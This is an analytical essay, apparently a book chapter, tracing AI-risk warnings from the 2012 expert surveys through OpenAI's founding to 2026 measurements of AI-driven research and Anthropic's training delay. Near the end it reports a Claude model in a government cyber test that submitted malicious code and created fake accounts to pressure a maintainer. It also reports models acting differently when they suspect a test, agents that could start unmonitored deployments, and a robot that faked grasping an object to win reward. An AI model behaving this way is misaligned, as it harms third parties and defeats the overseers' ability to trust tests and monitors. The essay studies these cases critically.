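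Musk's demon resembles the literal-minded magic in Wiener's 1960 essay, but Musk may not have read Wiener, since stories about magic that gets out of hand are common. There is much better evidence that Bostrom and Hassabis influenced him.

Russell was the only AI researcher among these well-known figures, and he had co-written the field's standard textbook. The others could draw attention to the warning but add little evidence for it. Partly because of their fame, newspapers illustrated the subject with pictures of the Terminator, a film robot that has little to do with Bostrom's argument.

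### What researchers expected

Vincent Müller and Bostrom had already asked specialists in 2012 and 2013 when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", assuming science continued without major disruption. They defined the term as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely superintelligence was within two years and within thirty years of that point. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies (31 percent). The table gives each group's median answers.

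| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence within 2 years after | Within 30 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
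| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent chance that its long-term effect would be extremely bad, an existential catastrophe. The most cited authors gave an 8 percent chance.

The sample leans towards believers. People who attended conferences on general AI supplied 42 percent of the replies, and they expected superintelligence to follow soonest. The most cited authors are a better guide to the field, but only 29 of them answered, and those who found the question silly may have been the least likely to reply. Still, these 29 took the subject seriously. They thought a fast takeoff unlikely, but a takeoff within thirty years about as likely as not.

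Later surveys reached a wider sample of researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of matching them, and a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become explosive in that time. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them to judge an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. Just over half of those asked gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

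These answers are compatible, because technology could advance ten times as fast without any machine surpassing people at everything. Researchers know the systems they build well but have no experience of an intelligence explosion, so the surveys mainly show that the idea was not confined to outsiders. The AAAI panel of 2009 had suggested reassuring the public that such an explosion was unlikely, but the surveys suggest that a good part of the field would have disagreed about how much reassurance to offer.

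### Puerto Rico

Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies. In January 2015 it held a closed meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, without journalists. Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom attended, as did Musk, the three founders of DeepMind, several members of the AAAI panel, and Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who then worked at Google. Some of the early writers could now put their case directly to people building the most advanced systems.

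The institute then published an open letter that called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". The letter asks that such systems do what people want them to, and mentions the possible end of disease and poverty before "potential pitfalls". It does not use the words "Singularity", "superintelligence" or "extinction". A longer document attached to the letter discusses verification, security, employment and the law. It takes up the possibility of an intelligence explosion only towards the end, alongside the AAAI panel's scepticism about one.

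Yudkowsky's institute had made a similar change, renaming itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, selling the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company. The same page describes the years from 2013 as the period when AI safety became mainstream and separated from transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans with technology.

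The letter's mild wording allowed thousands of people to sign, including Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, who did not expect a machine takeover. Somebody who worried only about faulty self-driving cars could sincerely sign it, so the letter is good evidence that researchers wanted more work on safety but poor evidence that they accepted the claims about speed or extinction. This hardly mattered for starting the research, since a method for making a system do what people want is useful whether or not those claims are true.

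Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute, a large sum for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the yearly budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so the gift equalled about five years of their combined spending. In July the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Some teams would study how machines could learn people's preferences by watching their behaviour. Others would study how systems could explain their decisions or how people could keep control of autonomous weapons.

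### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu and earlier a member of the AAAI panel, made the sceptics' best-known comparison. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars some day, and overpopulation might then be a pressing problem, but he argued that nobody could work on it productively now. He called talk of evil superintelligent robots an unnecessary distraction.

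Ng's point about productivity is stronger than his point about distance, since safety researchers had already spent years on designs that nobody built. But his comparison to a crowded Martian colony assumes that the problem would develop slowly and visibly. A colony would take generations to fill up, and people could stop sending ships. A fast takeoff might leave no time for a similar remedy. Ng also placed the crowded colony hundreds of years away, whereas the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050.

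Russell had already answered the claim that the danger was too remote. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. The story shows that a leading expert's confidence is a poor reason to make no preparations, though it doesn't show that AI was close, because experts have also been right to call many things impossible. Russell added that a machine could be dangerous without turning evil, since one that optimises a goal will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme, and that may include things people care about. Engineers could study this problem in existing systems, which also answers Ng's doubt about whether the work could be productive.

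Other critics objected that the subject drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. In October 2015 Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz listed programming errors, cyberattacks, misunderstood instructions and lost jobs among the risks that needed work. They considered doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction, but still wanted computer scientists to investigate the loss of control, however small and distant the risk. Critics were still raising the objection in 2024, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who counted misinformation, lost work, bias and invasions of privacy among AI's "catastrophic risks to society".

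Concern about long-term risk probably did not take money from these problems in 2015. Two institutes with $1 million a year each were too small to deprive other work of funding, Musk would probably not have spent his $10 million on the problem of biased software, and some of his grants paid for work on employment and weapons. The concern was more likely to take attention, because a newspaper that fills its page on AI with Hawking and the Terminator has no room there for a report on a court that uses faulty software to set bail.

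Some opponents wanted to end the discussion. Eden reports that an American think tank called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", and replies that such critics often attacked film plots rather than the arguments. The label fits Musk especially poorly, since he had invested in DeepMind and had helped found a competitor by the end of 2015.

### Someone other than Google

Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, published two blog posts about the danger in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He expected it to wipe people out through indifference, as people wash bacteria off their hands. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", because software that could improve itself would do so at an exponential rate. He thought it "sloppy,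 dangerous thinking" to accept that the danger was real but dismiss it as far away.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He proposed that companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers would have to work on computers with no network connection, and a person would have to approve each round of self-improvement. Governments would pay for safety research, and the first superhuman machine would have to detect others without interfering with them. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine, and he was not optimistic that the safeguards would stop anything but accidents. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints both posts in full, with a list of proposals.

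Altman was explicit about his influences. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for reading drafts, and gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, who later founded the AI company Anthropic.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a non-profit organisation, and Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. In their next exchange, in June, Altman set out a plan to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Litigation between the two men later made these emails public, and The Verge's *Evidence exhibits Elon Musk Sam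 Altman OpenAI trial* (2026) lists the June exchange as Exhibit 5.

Altman's reasoning closely resembles Vinge's claim that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets the technology first, though the emails don't show that he took it from Vinge. His reasoning also leaves out the possibility that regulation might slow careless builders down, which he had raised in a blog post a few months earlier.

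OpenAI was announced on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. In its founding statement, it promised to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a profit. It said that human-level AI could do enormous good or damage, and that when such AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. To be that laboratory, OpenAI would have to advance quickly as well as carefully.

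OpenAI's founders hoped that spreading AI widely would make it safer. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman as wanting AI to be available to everyone rather than "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He argued that if many people had AIs, most of those AIs would help contain the occasional bad actor. Six days after OpenAI launched, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which the Future of Life Institute reprinted. He compared the plan to preventing one country's monopoly on nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for building a bomb. He also objected that Altman kept asking who would use a superintelligence, as if it were an appliance.

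Altman's argument is about misuse by people. It hardly applies to machines with bad aims, because a thousand copies of a flawed system would share the flaw. It also depends on a takeoff slow enough that no system gets far ahead of the others. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk the essay. Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, largely accepted its point and wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup". Altman had already proposed a similar limit in a November 2015 email, published by OpenAI (2024), which suggested bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

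### Whether the warning slowed the race

At the trial in April 2026, Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a founder of Google, once called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Metz and colleagues date that quarrel to Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If they are right, the idea for the laboratory can't have come from the quarrel, because Altman had already proposed it in May, though the quarrel may have made Musk more determined.

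Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* describes lawyers arguing over how much Musk had cared about AI safety. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected his suit in May, but the verdict does not establish what the founders wanted ten years earlier. Their emails are better evidence than the testimony because they wrote them before they fell out, although Altman was also trying to win over Musk, who was rich and already distrusted Google.

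The founders' emails show that they soon began to think like competitors. Altman's team had planned to announce $100 million in funding, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers for OpenAI's new staff, and he asked Musk's permission to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and asked for "a high sense of urgency".

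In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 33 to 50 percent if each team knows only its own capability, skill matters as much as in the first example, and every team regards a rival's success as a catastrophe. If the third team halved the enmity between teams, the risk would fall to 25 percent. OpenAI could therefore have made the race safer by building trust with DeepMind, but Musk's emails suggest it did not.

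The money gives a rough idea of where the warning had most effect:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two main research institutes on AI risk, yearly budgets together | about $2 million |
| Musk's gift for safety grants, 2015 | $10 million |
| Musk's donations to OpenAI, in all | at least $38 million |
| Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2014 | $650 million |
| Pledges to OpenAI, 2015 | $1 billion |

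The pledges overstate the difference, because OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first years, and some of its spending went to safety research. But even Musk, who was as alarmed as anyone, gave nearly four times as much to a laboratory that would build AI as to research on making it safe.

Companies would have raced even if nobody had warned about AI. Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid for Hinton's team because its software worked. The warning probably still made the race faster. It helped DeepMind find its first large investor when few people would pay for general AI, and it gave Altman and Musk their stated reason for starting another laboratory. By the end of 2015 it had also led to a new field of research and one ethics board, but no laboratory had publicly slowed its work because of it. Altman had been preparing a public letter in favour of regulation, but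 in the June email he suggested holding it back until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

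## The warning tested against real systems, 2016 to 2026

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, the warning concerned machines that nobody had built. By the end of 2026, AI systems were doing part of the work of building their successors, so people could compare all four claims with how these systems behaved. But AI companies hold most of the evidence, and outsiders see only what the companies release.

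### Dates and forecasts

Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No machine yet meets his definition. Vinge's range, 2005 to 2030, has not ended. Solomonoff's figures came closest, with machines starting to speed up computer science in about 2025.

A predicted date can also be right by accident. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams worked out a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the growth of coal mining. Adams, who died decades before anyone built an electronic computer, later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Solomonoff's reasoning was much better, but one roughly correct date does not prove that it was sound.

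Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, the opposite of Good's error. The writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they scored 94 percent by September.

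Someone who underestimated how fast AI revenue and test scores would rise could still be right that growth will not run away. How much AI contributes to AI research matters more to that question.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In about 90 percent of the work, Claude at least did large pieces under close direction. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

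Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents its figures as a way for the public to follow what happens inside frontier AI companies. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

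So Anthropic used its own product to grade its own product. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If AI did a quarter of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would still take three quarters as long, a speedup of only 1.33 times.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the models' scores on a broad index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building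 AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

This is hard for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Progress has also sped up before for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started to train models to reason at length. METR compared the new pace with roughly that faster period, so the 2024 jump can't explain the latest one, but another change in training methods might explain part of it.

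If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the reasoning. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour:

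speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithms)²

A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms therefore needs four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the present figure at around ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Before METR's assessment, Redwood Research had guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up of labour would double progress, and had disputed an Anthropic estimate that implied about fortyfold. These estimates vary so widely that reports of how much faster people feel they are working are a poor guide to the pace of progress.

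### A test of research judgement

Some of the best public evidence comes from outside the large companies. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments, a skill that researchers call taste. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The tested model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote and ran the code in every task. Each attempt could use one processor for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

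Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, which means it needed about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

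Models were reaching an expert's result much sooner, but their final scores showed no such acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. An intelligence explosion would presumably need both faster progress to an expert's result and accelerating growth in final scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn also graded the originality of 540 of the models' submissions and found that none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the result may mostly reflect what anyone can do with one processor in 40 hours. But the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, which models rarely did.

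The tasks are also tidier than most research, since a program scored each submission, usually within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, so a laboratory could buy about 32 of the model's attempts for the price of one expert's.

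### Acceleration or explosion

If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress at its old pace in the year after October 2025. That speedup could come from a single lasting improvement in how people work, or it could be the start of a process in which each gain brings the next one sooner. The table shows total progress in each case, measured in years at the old pace.

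| Years since October 2025 | Pace doubles once and stays there | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 |

One year of data isn't enough to tell the columns apart. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising even if companies added people and computing power no faster than before. In Ord's terms, generation times would also have to keep falling.

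The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster each year even if no company's own growth speeds up, because the fastest-growing company makes up a rising share of the total. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times. If a company with revenue of 9 grows 3.5 times a year and another with revenue of 1 grows 10 times a year, their total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third.

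Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Jaffe and Sherburn used their trend to examine when progress in algorithms could sustain itself. It could do so across most of the range of published estimates of the returns to research if AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still went to people, it could do so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. The first condition was not met in August, because Claude did none of Anthropic's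 measured work on its own. Putting the same trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it mainly shows how much changing one number can move a forecast.

The record therefore supports the early writers' belief that AI would speed up its own development, but it does not yet show that this process will accelerate out of control.

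### A model that knew better

The claim about aims used to rest on thought experiments. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

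*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

This is good evidence against the hope that a machine will behave well once it understands what people consider wrong. The model could often state the objection and attacked anyway. It need not have wanted to hurt anyone, since Omohundro's argument requires only a task and a person in the way. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

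The episode is much weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Nothing in the institute's findings suggests that the model was protecting itself from shutdown or following a long-term plan of its own. The test also doesn't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use, with its safeguards on.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. For example, a model might attack in 40 percent of the runs it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it came to suspect a test in three runs out of four, its measured attack rate would fall to 10 percent, even though it would treat a real target the same way as before. This problem requires only that a model can recognise a test, not that it deliberately behaves well until it is strong, as in Bostrom's "treacherous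 turn".

Other evidence is mixed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In TasteVal, by contrast, an AI auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit their tasks and instructions, which they wrote to make cheating difficult. If they are right, a model's conduct still depends heavily on what its environment allows.

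### Whether there is time to prepare

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people can do, so total research effort would rise sharply once the two were comparable. They want people to prepare not only for the loss of control over AI, but also for new weapons of mass destruction, seizures of power with the help of AI, and competition for resources in space. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of thirteen days, with leaders who still needed as much sleep.

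Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a new method does little until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, which would give institutions time to adapt.

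They also doubt that safety can come mainly from the model itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put more effort into defences such as email filters. They want societies to become resilient to many kinds of failure, and they oppose restricting control of powerful AI to a few, because everyone else would then depend on them.

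The two sides disagree partly about where the danger would arise. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about slow adoption in hospitals, courts and factories. But an AI laboratory can use its own invention without waiting for customers, and the share of work that Claude led at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. A machine that escaped control inside a laboratory could also be dangerous before the rest of the economy adopted it.

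Anthropic's oversight figures give an example of preparation at that pace. Huamani reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there in August. Automatic monitors examined more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month and blocked about 0.002 percent, or roughly 20,000, according to IT之家. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people reviewed about 50 of them. This is ordinary security engineering of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, and it may work well, but people depend on machines to notice what the agents do wrong. Wiener had worried that human criticism would come too late, and in this system most flagged transcripts never receive it, because people read only about one in 2,000.

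AI could relieve this shortage of time by doing safety research as well. But it is doubtful that AI will help safety research as much as capability research, because good safety research is harder to score. Anthropic researchers built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the test's answers 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A capability researcher can often get a precise score from a program within minutes. The TasteVal experiment tentatively suggests that models lose half their efficiency when nobody gives them a score. If that is right, AI will speed up capability research more than safety research.

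People also disagreed about whether they had already crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. The company said in the autumn that it might "imminently" meet this threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise the people who took it, and even experts who were looking for this smaller step could not agree on when it happened.

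### From the pause letter to a six-week delay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. More than 30,000 people signed, most of whom had no power to stop the training. Elon Musk signed in the same month that he registered a new AI company. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and in May Google said it was training its next large model, Gemini.

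In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments would continue. As a trial, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

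| | Open letter, 2023 | Amodei, 2026 | Altman and Brockman, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would hold back | Every laboratory | Anthropic | Every laboratory that agrees |
| What they would hold back | Training beyond GPT-4 | One large training run | AI beyond an agreed level |
| For how long | At least six months | At least six weeks | Until safeguards are adequate |
| By early December 2026 | No leading laboratory had paused | Anthropic had begun the delay | A proposal |

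Anthropic could delay training by six weeks without anyone's consent, but the effect is small because research inside the company continues and its rivals have not stopped. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the six weeks. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix something, since its safety staff get the full six weeks.

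An agreement among laboratories could achieve far more, but they would need a way to measure the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. This can make models more capable without making them better at predicting text. A limit of this kind could reproduce Wiener's problem with purposes, because companies would aim to meet the number rather than serve its purpose.

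Antitrust law may also discourage AI companies from agreeing to slow down. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Even an unproven allegation gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence. Vinge had assumed that governments might try to stop a race and fail, but he did not consider that laws written to protect customers might discourage the competitors from stopping it themselves.

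His wider argument has held up fairly well. The companies describe the danger openly but keep building AI. The Decoder, a news site, quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, but it also sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Still, a laboratory has now publicly delayed a large training run for safety reasons, which none had done by the end of 2015.

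### What the early writers missed

Most early writers on machine aims pictured a programmer who had to state a goal. Turing and Good came closer to how models are now trained when they imagined teaching a machine like a child, but they did not foresee that it would learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A model trained on that writing picks up human ideas about harm. Yudkowsky and Bostrom understood that a superintelligence might know what people meant and not care, but they did not expect ordinary machines to know much about what people meant while people could still correct them.

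That helped with the safety problem, because a system that already understands much of what people want needs less explained to it. Its makers can also ask it questions, though the Mythos case is a warning against relying on the answers.

Researchers also began safety work on existing systems. In 2017 a team from the rival labs OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like the behaviour they wanted. After about 900 answers the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written down what a backflip is. This partly answers Minsky's point that people can't fully state their own wishes, because they can often recognise what they want when they see it. Versions of the method later helped turn language models into assistants.

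It also failed when a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People had rewarded what looked right. Yudkowsky had imagined the same mistake in his example of the tiny smiling faces, but here researchers could watch it happen, explain it and add visual cues to help people judge depth. The institute's replays of the July attack are similar work. Nobody could have run them in 1993, so part of the preparation the early writers wanted was impossible until the machines existed.

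They also tended to imagine a secret project that ends in a sudden announcement. Instead, companies released a series of imperfect systems, and hundreds of millions of people learned about AI's abilities and mistakes by using it. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages during 2019 so it could watch for misuse. Critics, regulators and outside researchers benefited from being able to test such models. But the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that the recent acceleration is visible only if one counts unreleased models. The public is getting used to AI gradually, but the models it knows are older and weaker than the ones companies are using to help build the next generation.
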